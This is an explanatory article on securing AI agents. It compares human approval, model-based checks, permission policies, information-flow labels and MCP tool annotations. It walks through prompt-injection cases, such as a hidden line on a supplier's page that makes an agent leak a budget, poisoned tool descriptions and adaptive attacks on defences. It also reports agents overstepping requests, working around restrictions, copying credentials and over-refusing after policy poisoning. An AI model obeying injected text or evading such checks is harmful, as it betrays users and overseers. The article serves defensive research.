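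Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, it replaced one ordinary prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check, in which a model reviews each action, blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic published these figures to support making the automated check its default. The testers also had less to lose because they were working in a test environment. They might have been more careful with their own projects, but that is unlikely to explain all of such a large gap.

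Progent's automatic narrowings would spare users many prompts, but even testers who had seen few prompts caught only 17% of dangerous commands. This is a particular problem for a system that relies on asking people less often.

Perhaps people would make better decisions if the questions were clearer. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a 2026 study of 290 reports of agents harming files, found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a user can't tell from a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` what the script will do to their files. A question like "Allow the agent to message Carol?" is much easier to understand.

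But Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found that plain language was not enough. In the study, 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action, and a second had a model review them. The third group set standing rules in advance for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

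The standing rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but the share of overreach they blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower than with approval of each action. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in this group, 133 did so because the participant approved them at the time.

Yan compared each of the three designs as a whole, so the study can't show why the rules did worse. People may have treated "is this kind of action acceptable?" and "did I ask for this?" as the same question. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, recommends keeping the two questions separate. A user may be happy for an agent to send email in general but not want it to send a particular email.

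A model doesn't get tired, but it still makes mistakes. The check in Claude Code receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes tool results, which could contain injected text, and the agent's explanations, which might persuade the model to approve an action. In the March tests, the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped.

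In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. A request to "clean up the PR", for example, doesn't clearly permit the agent to overwrite the project's history. Judging consent is also the hardest part of approving an expansion in Progent or ToolFence. The solver can establish that an update would let the agent write to Carol, but somebody still has to work out whether the user would want that.

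Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. A reasonable arrangement would refuse expansions by default for payments and deletions, let a model judge the less serious ones, and leave people to review only the few cases where a mistake would do serious harm. None of the studies described here tested that combination.

### Have attackers adapted to these defences?

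Most of the results above come from attacks that researchers wrote before the defence existed, whereas a real attacker can study the defence first. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier generation of defences, which trained models to resist injected text or tried to detect it. Many had reported attack success rates near zero. When Nasr and colleagues designed attacks specifically against twelve of them, the rate rose above 90% for most.

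Progent has resisted attacks better so far. Shi and colleagues tried three attacks on the model that writes its permission updates, including an automated search for effective wording, and approved every expansion. Narisetty and colleagues report that the attacks succeeded roughly 0.5% to 4.2% of the time.

Narisetty and colleagues then ran their own test with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, as both agent and policy writer. In a new attack, they presented the harmful action as a routine step the user had already authorised, hoping the model would add it to the policy. The average attack success rate was 25.8% with no defence, 4.2% with Progent under a standard attack and 2.6% with Progent under the new one.

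The new attack may have done worse because the wording that made the action look harmless to the policy writer also made the instruction less forceful, so the agent followed it less often. The researchers acknowledge that their low figure may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence. One of the three task groups had no successful attacks even without Progent, so the comparison depends on the other two.

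The drawbacks were much greater than in Progent's own tests. Utility under attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1%, and each task needed about 15 times as many calls to the model. A 7-billion-parameter model probably writes worse policies than GPT-4o, which would explain some of the lost utility. A company that wants to save money by using a small model to write the policies should first test how much utility it would lose.

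*guardscope* (2026) calls this the only published adaptive test of a policy-based monitor, but that overlooks the tests by Progent's own designers. Even with those tests, the evidence is limited, and even more so for ToolFence. AgentLAB's attackers refined their text over many attempts, but they did so against a different model and without ToolFence. Li and colleagues then replayed the finished attacks. An attacker who knew about ToolFence would probably target the judge that grants exceptions.

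*Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) gives some idea of what such an attacker might achieve. It tested CoDA, a system that uses a policy to restrict what an agent can do, against attacks designed with the defence in mind. When the researchers supplied the correct policy, no attack succeeded in any of AgentDojo's four areas. When a language model chose the policy, attacks succeeded in around 10% of banking scenarios and in none of the other three areas. The enforcement was the same in both cases, so the banking failures came from the choice of policy.

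An attacker may also want to make a policy too strict. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026) studies a defence that learns new rules from records of harmful runs. A single successful injection could produce a rule so broad that the agent refused legitimate work, and the rule stayed in place during later normal use. Progent writes a new policy for each request, which should limit this kind of damage to one task. ToolFence keeps the general form of approved permissions, but not their values, for later sessions, so a mistaken approval could last longer.

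That attack works only if the agent follows the first injection, and three newer models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3, ignored the injections in the study. Other recent models have also improved. In July 2026, Trajectory Labs, working for Anthropic, tested coding agents on 72 attack scenarios, with ten attempts at each. Attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded 0.09% of the time on average with no permission checks, and never with the automated check. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the rates were 19.03% with full access and 5.83% with OpenAI's automated review.

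These attacks had been optimised against an older Claude model, so they were not adaptive either. But they suggest that a policy would add less to the most resistant models of 2026 than Progent's test implies, because the test's 39.9% starting point comes from GPT-4o. A policy could still add a lot to other models, and it can stop an agent that goes too far even when there is no attacker.

Narisetty and colleagues didn't try to reach the attacker's goal using only calls that the policy allowed, an obvious attack that they left for later work.

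## What harm can come from calls that are each permitted?

An attacker who can use only permitted calls can still do harm by combining them. Suppose an office manager asks an agent to check how much money remains in the furniture budget, look up the price of a chair on a supplier's website, and ask the supplier for a quote for as many chairs as the budget allows. The agent needs three calls, and a monitor enforces a contract on each:

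| Call | Contract | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| `read_file("budget.xlsx")` | The manager may open this file, and the tool changes nothing | Yes |
| `read_page(supplier_site)` | The site is on the approved list, and the tool only reads | Yes |
| `send_message(supplier, text)` | The manager named this recipient, and the text is under 2,000 characters | Yes |

The file shows $9,000 remaining, and the web page gives a price of $150 per chair. The page also contains a hidden line claiming that sales staff can answer only if the buyer states the full budget. So the agent writes: "Please quote for 60 chairs. Our budget is $9,000." The supplier now has little reason to offer a discount.

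The manager asked for all three calls. ToolFence's check on where arguments come from would allow the recipient and probably wouldn't restrict the message text. A ban on budget figures in messages wouldn't work either, because the manager may want to send the same figures to the finance director. The message is a leak because of a file the agent read two calls earlier, and a monitor that checks one call at a time doesn't take that file into account.

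Data can also spread in this way without an attacker. In *MCPHunt*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave agents 147 ordinary tasks on eight non-malicious servers. They planted fake credentials in the agents' files and databases, then searched later calls for exact copies. Some tasks, such as "copy everything", required the agent to copy the credentials. Others needed only a summary, report or script, so the agent could have left the credentials out. In this second group, five models still copied credentials across a boundary in 11.5% to 41.3% of runs. Most destinations were other files, databases and scripts, so not all were leaks to outsiders, but the original file's access rules no longer protected the copies. Detailed warnings in the prompt cut the rate to as low as 0.3%, though the effect varied between models and general reminders did little.

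### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three things that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. In the furniture example, each call supplies one of them. A single tool can also supply several. An email account, for instance, holds private data and can receive messages from any stranger. In the Pac-Man attack, GitHub's server supplied all three.

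It is hard to list every way an agent can leak data. Willison points out that any tool that requests a web address can do it, even if it only loads an image, because the address itself can contain the stolen text. A tool that reads web pages can therefore also send data, unless something limits which sites it contacts. He advises people who combine tools themselves to avoid giving an agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out all at once.

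The Model Context Protocol maintainers also describe risk as "a property of the session, not of any single server", because users routinely mix tools from several servers. A tool that searches email is much less dangerous in a session with no way to send anything. The host cannot learn what else the session contains from any annotation on that tool.

The current annotations also fit the trifecta poorly. Dumbris (2026) observes in *MCP Tool Annotations* that no hint marks a tool that reads sensitive data, and that the open-world hint covers both reading outside content and sending data out.

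Avoiding the combination would protect the budget, but it would also rule out the manager's request and much of what people want from an assistant. A less drastic approach allows all three tools and tracks what the agent has actually read.

### Labels for secrecy and trust

Information-flow control attaches labels to data, carries them along as a program uses the data, and checks them before any data leaves. Dorothy Denning published a mathematical model of it in 1976. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies it to agents in a Microsoft system called FIDES.

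Each piece of data gets two labels. The label for trust is T (trusted) or U (untrusted, meaning that an attacker could have written it). The label for secrecy can be simply "public" or "private", or it can be the set of people who may read the data. When an agent mixes data, the result takes the more restrictive label of each kind. With ⊔ for this combination,

T ⊔ U = U

{A, B, C} ⊔ {B, C, D} = {A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

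Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example with no attacker. Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered emails. One is from Priya and contains a preview of the quarterly sales. Another is from Marco, who is curious about the sales but isn't allowed to see them yet. Once the agent has read both, only {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex} may read anything it writes, so it can't reply to Marco without approval. If Priya had copied Marco in on her email, the agent could have replied to him automatically.

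The basic method assumes that everything in a model's context influenced its output, because it is hard to tell which parts did. Everything the model writes therefore gets the combined label of everything it has read. Security engineers call the context "tainted" once it contains untrusted or private data. The method is crude, but it prevents the agent from removing a label by paraphrasing, translating or encoding the data.

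Before a call runs, a program checks the labels against two rules:

- Trusted action: nothing untrusted may have influenced the decision to make the call, or any argument that matters.
- Permitted flow: if the call sends data d to recipients R, then R ⊆ readers(d).

In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) allow a tool that sends data to run if it satisfies either rule. A user can then deliberately share a private file, because the request comes from a trusted context, but a stranger's text can't trigger the same disclosure.

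### The labels in the furniture example

Here is how the labels change during the manager's request:

| What enters the context | Its own label | Label of the whole context |
|---|---|---|
| The manager's request | Trusted, public | Trusted, public |
| The budget file | Trusted, company only | Trusted, company only |
| The supplier's page | Untrusted, public | Untrusted, company only |

The agent now tries to send its message to the supplier. The call fails the first rule because the page is in the context, and the second because the supplier doesn't work for the company. The monitor blocks it without having to find the hidden line or recognise the budget in the text.

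The rules stop the message only when all three parts of the trifecta are present. The agent could send it if it had not read the page, because the context would still be trusted, or if it had not read the budget, because there would be nothing private to protect.

They would also stop an innocent version of the task, in which the page has no hidden text and the message is only "Please quote for 60 chairs". The monitor's objection has some merit even then, because the supplier can multiply 60 by its own price and get $9,000. The host could ask the manager to approve the message, but he may not have noticed this either.

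FIDES tries to avoid such refusals by hiding untrusted data from the main model. It stores the page in a variable and shows the main model only the variable's name, so the context stays trusted. A second model with no tools can read the page and return an answer in a fixed form, such as "yes" or "no". The main model can pass the variable to another tool, or read the answer if the policy allows that small risk.

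An attacker can extract very little information through a yes-or-no answer, but more through a number. Suppose the second model receives both the budget and the page to work out how many chairs to order. The hidden text could cause it to answer with the budget, 9,000, instead of 60, and a policy that allowed any number in the message would let that answer go to the supplier.

### What FIDES gains and costs

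Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. By their count, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent. Hiding untrusted data reduced this to 21, and enforcing the rules as well reduced it to zero. AgentDojo's own scoring counted three successes against the full system. The researchers rejected such cases on inspection because the rules had blocked the call, the policy allowed the action, or the attack had only changed some text. Their zero therefore means that no attack broke the policy, but it doesn't rule out harm.

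The labels were also unusually good because the researchers marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. A company can't know in advance which fields attackers will use.

The rules reduced the share of ordinary tasks that agents completed with no attack:

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no rules | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
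| Ordinary, with labels and rules | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with rules | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Hiding data recovered part of the loss everywhere except in travel, where GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, raised the travel figure to 68%. But a better model can't fix every failure, because many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the rules forbid if an attacker could have written the file.

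Kolluri and colleagues, who include several of FIDES's designers, argue that this comparison is unfair to FIDES because a careful company would make an unprotected agent ask for approval before every consequential action. They therefore counted the tasks each agent could finish without asking anyone. With o3-mini, an ordinary agent finished 24.3% of tasks this way, FIDES 50.1% and their new system, Prudentia, 59.1%. Prudentia gives the model information about the labels and rules so that the model can take them into account when planning.

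Prudentia can also prompt the user to endorse a whole document. If an email lists ten jobs, the user answers one question instead of ten. I am wary of this feature because if the user overlooks an instruction hidden in the email, the agent will treat it as trusted for every later call. The tests assume that people refuse harmful requests, but most of Anthropic's testers did not.

Both systems also assume that tool descriptions are trustworthy, so a poisoned description doesn't taint the context. In Microsoft's invoice scenario, the instruction to send thirty invoices arrived in a description, so the context would have counted as trusted, and the "either rule" policy could have let the invoices go out. Requiring a permitted flow every time would stop them if the outside server was not an approved reader, but users would need approval to share anything more widely. A host could instead label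 outside descriptions as untrusted, but because it loads them before the first call, every session that used an outside server would start tainted.

### SEP-1913: labels that can only rise

A host can't check labels it doesn't have, and the server that supplies a file often has the best information about whether the file is private. SEP-1913, a Specification Enhancement Proposal by Sam Morrow of GitHub and Robert Reichel of OpenAI, would let MCP servers pass this information on. The labels could include whether a result is sensitive or private, whether it comes from the open world, whether it shows signs of malicious activity, and where it came from, according to a November 2025 summary on the discussion page of Model Context Protocol's *SEP-1862*. A server could label each item separately in a mixed result, such as a list of search hits.

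According to Dumbris, sensitivity under this proposal can rise during a session but never fall. If s<sub>n</sub> is the session's level after n results and r is the level of the next result, then

s<sub>n+1</sub> = max(s<sub>n</sub>, r)

Suppose the levels are low, medium and high. An agent that reads a holiday rota (low), the budget (high) and a public web page (low) ends the session at high. The yes-or-no marks work the same way, so one private result makes the whole session private, and the list of sources only grows.

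This rule prevents an attacker from lowering the level by getting the agent to read something harmless afterwards. It is also inconvenient, because if the manager opens the payroll in the morning, the session is still at the highest level when he wants to order lunch.

Like the existing hints, these marks can be false. A malicious server could leave its own text unmarked, or it could mark everything as highly sensitive to stop the agent from sending anything for the rest of the session. Even accurate marks give no protection unless the host enforces a rule that uses them.

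Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter* (April 2026) still lists SEP-1913 as a draft. The group discussing the draft can only make recommendations, and it has left open whether results should carry annotations at all.

Microsoft has gone ahead with labels in MCP's general metadata field and plans to bring its own proposal to the MCP community. With Microsoft's help, GitHub's server can now label content from public repositories as public and untrusted, and content from private repositories as private and trusted. A host that enforces these labels would have stopped the Pac-Man attack, because the agent could not have posted publicly after reading both the stranger's issue and the private repositories. The agent could still copy a fix between two private projects, which Invariant Labs' limit of one repository per session would block.

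Protection also depends on the default labels. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes an experimental version of FIDES for developers that treats unlabelled tools as trusted and public, so one forgotten label can switch off the protection for that tool's data. The existing MCP annotations have the safer default, because a missing hint is treated as the worst case.

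### Harm through text, omissions and bad decisions

Some attacks cause harm through the agent's answer, without any forbidden call. The supplier's page could falsely claim that the chairs meet fire regulations, and the agent might repeat this to the manager, who then buys them. Costa and colleagues treat answers to the user as harmless in their rules. They note that a malicious email could also make the second model return an empty summary. A host could warn users when an answer relies on untrusted data, but nearly every answer based on the web does, so users would probably stop noticing the warning.

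An answer can also leak data. If it contains an image link and the host loads the image, the request can carry stolen text to an address the attacker chose. Microsoft suggests treating links to unapproved sites as public channels, so that the permitted-flow rule applies to them too.

An agent can reveal a secret through what it leaves unchanged. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who shares a page of true and false statements about someone's health and asks the agent to tidy it up. The agent writes nothing private, but it leaves the true statements in place, which tells the attacker which ones are true. FIDES restricts the data that goes into a call, but not what an observer can infer from the agent's choice of calls. Costa and colleagues explain that closing this gap would essentially mean banning every publicly visible action after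 the agent had read anything private.

Shim and colleagues built FlowSeal to catch such leaks. It intercepts every call that writes or shares data, and where necessary a separate model compares the proposed output with the protected records, without seeing the attacker's conversation. Across their tests, agents using FlowSeal leaked between 0% and 3.3% of protected items and completed 72.4% of ordinary tasks, compared with 75.9% under the best of the other defences. In a test with real Gmail and Notion accounts, the tidying attack leaked 34.7% of items under an earlier defence and none under FlowSeal. These results are good, but the check against protected records depends on a model's judgement, and the tests did not cover prompt injection or malicious tools.

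Labels don't help when the agent makes a bad decision with trusted data. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to change a bank password if it finds a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the transactions' descriptions because an attacker could have written them. The agent looked only at dates and amounts, decided that a large payment was suspicious and changed the password. It had read nothing untrusted, so the call satisfied the rules. Kolluri and colleagues accept that information-flow control can't prevent hallucinations or misread requests, and that it can replace human approval only as a defence against attacks.

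### When everything is tainted

The longer a session lasts, the more its labels restrict what the agent can do. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls the end state "label explosion", in which every piece of data carries every label and the labels no longer distinguish anything. An agent that has read one web page and one private file can't send a routine message, even if the message has nothing to do with either.

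Several remedies require extra work or accept some risk. Costa and colleagues cite a method that finds which earlier messages influenced a reply, then regenerates the reply from those alone, so it inherits fewer labels. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests measuring how much information an output carries about each source, instead of assuming it carries everything. It also suggests looser labels for signed material, such as documentation from a known publisher, although postmark-mcp showed that a known author can still be malicious.

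The simplest remedy is to start a new session, which clears the context and its labels. This is safe only if nothing tainted carries over. Many agents keep notes between sessions, and an agent might have saved the supplier's hidden line as a helpful tip about stating the full budget. Cai and Wen (2026) argue in *Ghost in the Agent* that tracking has to follow data through such memories and through its influence on later decisions. Their system, NeuroTaint, traced these flows much better than a FIDES-style tracker on their own benchmark of 400 scenarios. However, it works offline, from records of what the agent has done, so it can help explain a leak but can't block the message.

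## Do binding rules belong in the tool interface?

A host that tracks secrets or limits payments needs facts about its tools, such as which ones delete files or contact outsiders. A tool's author usually knows these facts best, but may also be an attacker. The people who write the MCP standard therefore disagree about how much a tool should declare about itself and what a host should do with the declaration.

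### Hints that can only reassure

MCP's annotations arrived in March 2025. These are the four hints, with the defaults that Model Context Protocol lists:

| Hint | What it tells the host | If missing, the host assumes | What the opposite value might lead a host to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | Whether the tool only reads | It makes changes | Skip the confirmation dialog |
| `destructiveHint` | Whether changes can destroy something | They can | Skip the warning |
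| `idempotentHint` | Whether repeating a call is safe | It isn't | Retry after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | Whether the tool deals with outside parties | It does | Trust the output more |

A host should assume the worst about an unlabelled tool, so a hint changes the host's behaviour only if it makes the tool look safer. A malicious server would choose hints that do this.

Justin Spahr-Summers, who co-created MCP, raised this problem in a review of the original proposal. He thought the information would be very useful if hosts could trust it, but asked how a host could use a flag "knowing that it's not trustable". Basil Hosmer went further and argued that hosts should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even the tool's display title.

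The specification settled on a compromise in which hosts are to distrust hints from untrusted servers, but each host decides how much weight to give them. The documentation for the C# software kit, Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, has a stricter rule that hosts should never base decisions about using a tool on annotations from an untrusted server.

### The maintainers' answer

In March 2026, the maintainers proposed some questions for judging new annotations. One was whether the proposal is a hint or a contract. "Hints inform decisions; contracts enforce them," wrote Model Context Protocol. If an annotation is useful only when it is true, its author is asking for a contract, and the maintainers would put that in one of three other places:

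- The authorization layer decides what a credential permits. The single-use refund token would belong here.
- The transport carries messages between the host and the server.
- The runtime is the software that runs the agent and its tools. Monitors and sandboxes work here.

By this test, the read-only hint is close to a contract. The maintainers accept that a host can't act on the hint when it comes from an untrusted server, because skipping a confirmation makes sense only if the tool really is read-only. The hint is more useful inside a company that runs its own servers, where it can still be wrong by mistake but is unlikely to be deliberately false.

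Another question was what a host would do differently because of the annotation. Jonathan Hefner, a maintainer, had asked this about an early draft of a proposal for many new labels. The maintainers also suggested testing new labels in MCP's general metadata field first. That works when one company controls both the host and the server, but an off-the-shelf host won't act on a label it wasn't built to handle.

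### The case for richer declarations

Model Context Protocol describes two camps among MCP's users. Developers of autonomous agents see confirmation prompts as friction and rely on sandboxes, while large companies that run many tools want more labels than MCP has. GitHub and OpenAI staff wrote SEP-1913, which proposes sensitivity labels, after finding gaps while running MCP in production.

Their argument is largely about scale. A company may want to stop an agent from messaging outsiders once it has read private data. To enforce this across hundreds of tools, the agent's host has to know which tools read private data and which send messages. If each tool's author labeled the tool once, every host could use the labels. The labels wouldn't have to be perfectly reliable, because a policy engine could compare them with other evidence.

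One label for a whole tool can also be too coarse. Suppose a file tool takes either "read" or "delete" as an argument. Its author has to label it as destructive, so a cautious host will ask for confirmation before every read. The group that discusses annotations is considering whether to let labels vary by call, and SEP-1862 would add a check before a call runs.

Hosts hardly use the labels they already have, which weakens this case. In March 2026, according to the maintainers, no host let users filter tools by annotation or showed annotations in its approval prompts. Most hosts treated installing a server as a sign of trust and made no further distinction. The nearest equivalent to filtering was GitHub's read-only mode, which about 17% of users had switched on.

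### Where the proposals stand

The March post listed five open proposals for annotations or closely related features. The July 2026 Model Context Protocol specification adopted none of them, and its changelog records no change to tool annotations. The annotation group's charter, dated April 2026, lists four draft proposals for discussion.

The four drafts don't appear to be a priority for the next version either. Model Context Protocol (2026) updated its roadmap on 16 November and moved the next release from December to 30 March 2027. The drafts aren't on the roadmap, and its only item on annotations concerns a different kind, which marks content's intended audience and priority. Few developers have adopted those annotations, and the maintainers may deprecate them. Proposals that aren't on the roadmap can still be accepted, but they wait longer for review and must meet a higher standard,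 and the review window closes in mid-January.

With the July version, Model Context Protocol (2026) also began requiring a matching test before a new standard feature can become final. Such a test could show that software sends and reads a label correctly, but not that the tool's author labeled the tool truthfully.

The roadmap gives much more attention to authorization. It includes plans for a standard way for agents to identify themselves, and for tokens that work only for holders who can prove they have a key. It also says that sub-agents should get narrower rights than the agents that start them. This fits the maintainers' answer in March that they are leaving annotations as hints and working on binding rules elsewhere.

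### What a schema can check since July 2026

Schemas are the exception, because they are part of the tool interface and a program can enforce them. Until July 2026, the top level of an input schema could contain only a type, a list of arguments and a list of required arguments. Developers could restrict each argument separately but couldn't write a rule that connected several.

McBride and Hungerford (2026), in *Tools inputSchema & outputSchema Conform to JSON Schema 2020-12*, proposed removing this restriction. Their proposal is now final, and the official changelog lists it as part of the July specification. An input schema must still describe an object, meaning a set of named arguments.

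Caldeira (2026), in *Improving tool-call reliability with JSON Schema 2020-12*, shows the difference with a bank's `transfer_funds` tool. In the older version, the description says that transfers over $10,000 need a compliance code. The newer version puts the rule in the schema, here in shortened form:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "if": {
    "required": ["amount"],
    "properties": { "amount": { "exclusiveMinimum": 10000 } }
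  },
  "then": { "required": ["compliance_approval_code"] }
}
```

The full schema also uses the keyword `oneOf` to separate internal transfers from wire transfers, so an agent can't mix their arguments.

In Caldeira's demonstration, an agent tried to transfer $12,500 without a required code. Both versions of the tool rejected the transfer. The older version passed the call to the bank's ledger, which enforced the same rule, and returned only "transfer rejected", and the agent stopped. The newer version caught the mistake before the call reached the ledger and named the missing field, so the agent took the code from the user's prompt, tried again and completed the transfer.

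The schema's practical advantage is that general-purpose software can find the mistake and name the field before the tool runs. The demonstration doesn't show that the schema made the bank safer, since neither version recorded an illegal transfer. It also doesn't show that agents ignore prose, since Caldeira deliberately left the code out of the first call because a capable model will often include it on the first try. The older tool could also have returned a clearer error. Model Context Protocol already recommends errors that help a model correct itself, such as one explaining that a departure date must be in the future.

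The schema also contained the compliance code, so any agent could read it. Caldeira explains that the code was a placeholder and that a real bank would verify approval on its server. A schema can require a code, but it can't establish that a manager approved a particular transfer.

Several other rules remain out of reach for a fixed schema:

- It can't require a departure date to be in the future, because it doesn't know today's date.
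- It can't require a return date to be later than the departure date, because JSON Schema has no keyword for comparing two arguments.
- It can't check that an account has enough money because, as with the $80 refund limit, it doesn't see the records.

Richer schemas also make new attacks possible. A schema can refer to another schema at a web address, so a malicious tool definition could make the host request addresses inside a company's network. McBride and Hungerford therefore forbid software from automatically following outside references. They also recommend limiting a schema's depth and the time spent checking it, because a complicated enough schema could tie up the program that reads it.

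### Will the new rules be enforced?

A rule that the standard permits may still fail to reach the model or the program that should check it. In *Measuring tool input schema fidelity*, Hungerford (2026) gave the schemas of six demonstration tools to 24 models, with 20 trials for each combination. Many models followed the schemas every time, but some companies' interfaces rejected the schemas before they reached the model.

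Anthropic's interface and an older OpenAI one both rejected any schema with `oneOf` at the top level. Caldeira's transfer tool has such a schema, so a host that used Claude would have to give the model a simpler one and check the call against the full schema itself.

Hungerford also found that neither the TypeScript nor the Python software kit for MCP checks these schemas faithfully by default. McBride and Hungerford's proposal requires software to validate inputs, but if a developer publishes a strict schema and changes nothing else, the schema may not be fully enforced. Developers can fix this by adding a suitable validator, as Hungerford did for the demonstration servers.

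### How well do hosts write their own rules?

If binding rules belong outside the tool interface, the developers of agent software have to write good ones. Weng and colleagues provide the best evidence on how well developers do this. Across their 40 open-source systems, they counted 5,017 constraints that developers had placed around calls to a model. Code checked 70.5% of these. Another 7.6% couldn't be broken because the program withheld the access needed to break them. The rest were only requests in the prompt.

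The most consequential calls had no better protection. The researchers call a model's output decision-relevant if it can determine what the program does next or run as code:

| How the constraint is enforced | Where outputs are decision-relevant | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Only requested in the prompt | 20.5% | 22.1% |
| Unbreakable because access is withheld | 6.7% | 9.8% |

The same pattern appeared within individual systems. Of the 23 systems with enough constraints to compare, 18 protected their decision-relevant calls no more strongly than their other calls.

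The researchers also compared the code with the constraints that each call needed and found gaps in how it enforced 63% of them. Most often, the code tested the right property but only for some values or on some paths. Gaps were most common in the stage after the model's reply, even though code enforced 97% of the constraints that developers had written for that stage. Much of that code tidied up replies or retried failed calls. Only 114 constraints in the collection limited a value to a list or range.

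A system can have a check that works poorly. STORM, which writes encyclopedia-style articles, prompts a model to judge whether a topic is acceptable and rejects the topic only if the reply starts with "No". It therefore approves the topic if the reply starts with a lower-case "no" or is a refusal to answer.

Developers were also reluctant to withhold tools. Their programs made violations impossible in only 25% of the cases where the researchers judged that they should. In another 40%, the programs used an ordinary check, which a bug can defeat.

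These findings weaken the case for leaving everything to the host, but they don't show that tool authors would do better. The study covered the programs around models, not declarations in MCP.

The two approaches can also support each other. In all five runs of one test, the model invented a tool identifier that happened to exist in the full catalogue, and JARVIS, a general-purpose assistant, used that tool even though it hadn't offered it to the model. No attacker was involved, and checking the identifier against the list of offered tools would have caught the mistake. Weng and colleagues recommend that frameworks enforce what the tools declare by rejecting, by default, tool names and arguments outside those declarations.

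### What prose does well

Suppose a shop's agent has two tools, `refund_order` and `replace_order`, and both require the number of a paid order. A customer writes that a mug arrived broken and was meant as a birthday present for Saturday. The order meets both tools' preconditions, so the agent has to work out what the customer wants. The descriptions can help by explaining that a replacement suits people who still want the item and can wait three days. A contract could record that one tool returns money and the other sends goods, but no program could tell from the shop's records which would satisfy this customer.

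Prose can also tell the model how a tool behaves while the model is planning. Model Context Protocol recommends that the description of a tool for creating shopping baskets include when baskets expire, so that the model knows before creating one. If a basket has expired, the error should indicate this, and the model can create a new one.

The attacks described earlier are some of the clearest evidence that wording affects which tool a model picks. In one benchmark, ToolHijacker nearly always got GPT-4o to select a malicious tool, using only the text of the tool's definition. Honest tool authors can also use wording to help an agent find the right tool. But none of the tests described here compares a good description with a poor one for the same legitimate tool, so they don't show how large that benefit is.

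Human-readable text can even outweigh the formal parts of a schema. In Hungerford's test, some options had both a machine value and a display title. Two Gemini 3.1 models returned the title, which made the call invalid. A follow-up test found that Google's interface was losing the machine values before they reached the models, so the models were working from the text they received.

Clear wording from the user mattered less. Hungerford repeated most of the trials with more natural requests that left out the original prompts' hints, and 115 of 128 comparable results stayed the same. The largest drops occurred when weaker models were given difficult schemas. For example, Gemma 4 31B followed the top-level `oneOf` in 65% of trials with the original prompt and in none with the more natural one.

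Prose descriptions work less well when there are many of them. According to the Model Context Protocol's August 2026 roadmap post, models tend to make worse choices as the list of tools grows. The roadmap includes a plan to let servers reveal their tools gradually. *Contract2Tool* got a similar benefit by using formal records to hide tools that the agent didn't need yet, though the agent still read the descriptions of the remaining tools.

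Prose is unreliable as a security measure. Weng and colleagues tried three fixes that only added a label to the prompt marking outside text as untrusted. One removed the attack's effect, one changed nothing, and in the third case the attack hadn't worked even without the label. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) reports that when Claude took unintended actions on real websites, it mostly worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

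The model's judgement still stops some attacks. In Weng and colleagues' tests, 22 flaws never led to harm, and in 15 of those cases the model or the service running it declined to produce the dangerous value. That protection can disappear when a company switches models.

### Three designs compared

These are the main differences between leaving a rule in prose, enforcing a tool's own declaration, and writing the rule entirely in the host:

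| | Prose only | Tool declares, host enforces | Host writes the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author of the rule | Tool's author | Tool's author | Company running the agent |
| What applies it | The model | A program | A program |
| If the agent makes a mistake | It may notice or recover | The host blocks calls that break the declaration | The host blocks calls that break its rules |
| If an attacker deceives the agent | Protection depends on the model | Calls that fit the declaration still run | The host can also limit the recipient or amount for this user |
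| If the tool is malicious | Its text can steer the agent | Its author can declare whatever suits the attack | The host can limit what the tool receives |
| When a new tool arrives | The agent can use it at once | The agent can use it at once | Somebody has to write rules first |

The bank transfer shows why one author can't supply every rule. The bank knows what a valid account number looks like and which transfers need approval, but not which suppliers a customer company pays. The company knows its suppliers, but would have trouble keeping up with changes to the bank's formats and limits. So it makes sense for the bank to publish its conditions in the schema, and for the company's host to add a list of permitted accounts. The bank should also enforce its conditions on its server, because it can't rely on every customer's host to do so.

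How the host combines the two sets of rules matters a great deal. Let H be the set of calls that the host's own rules allow, and T the set that the tool's declaration allows. If a call has to satisfy both, the agent can make only the calls in

H ∩ T ⊆ H

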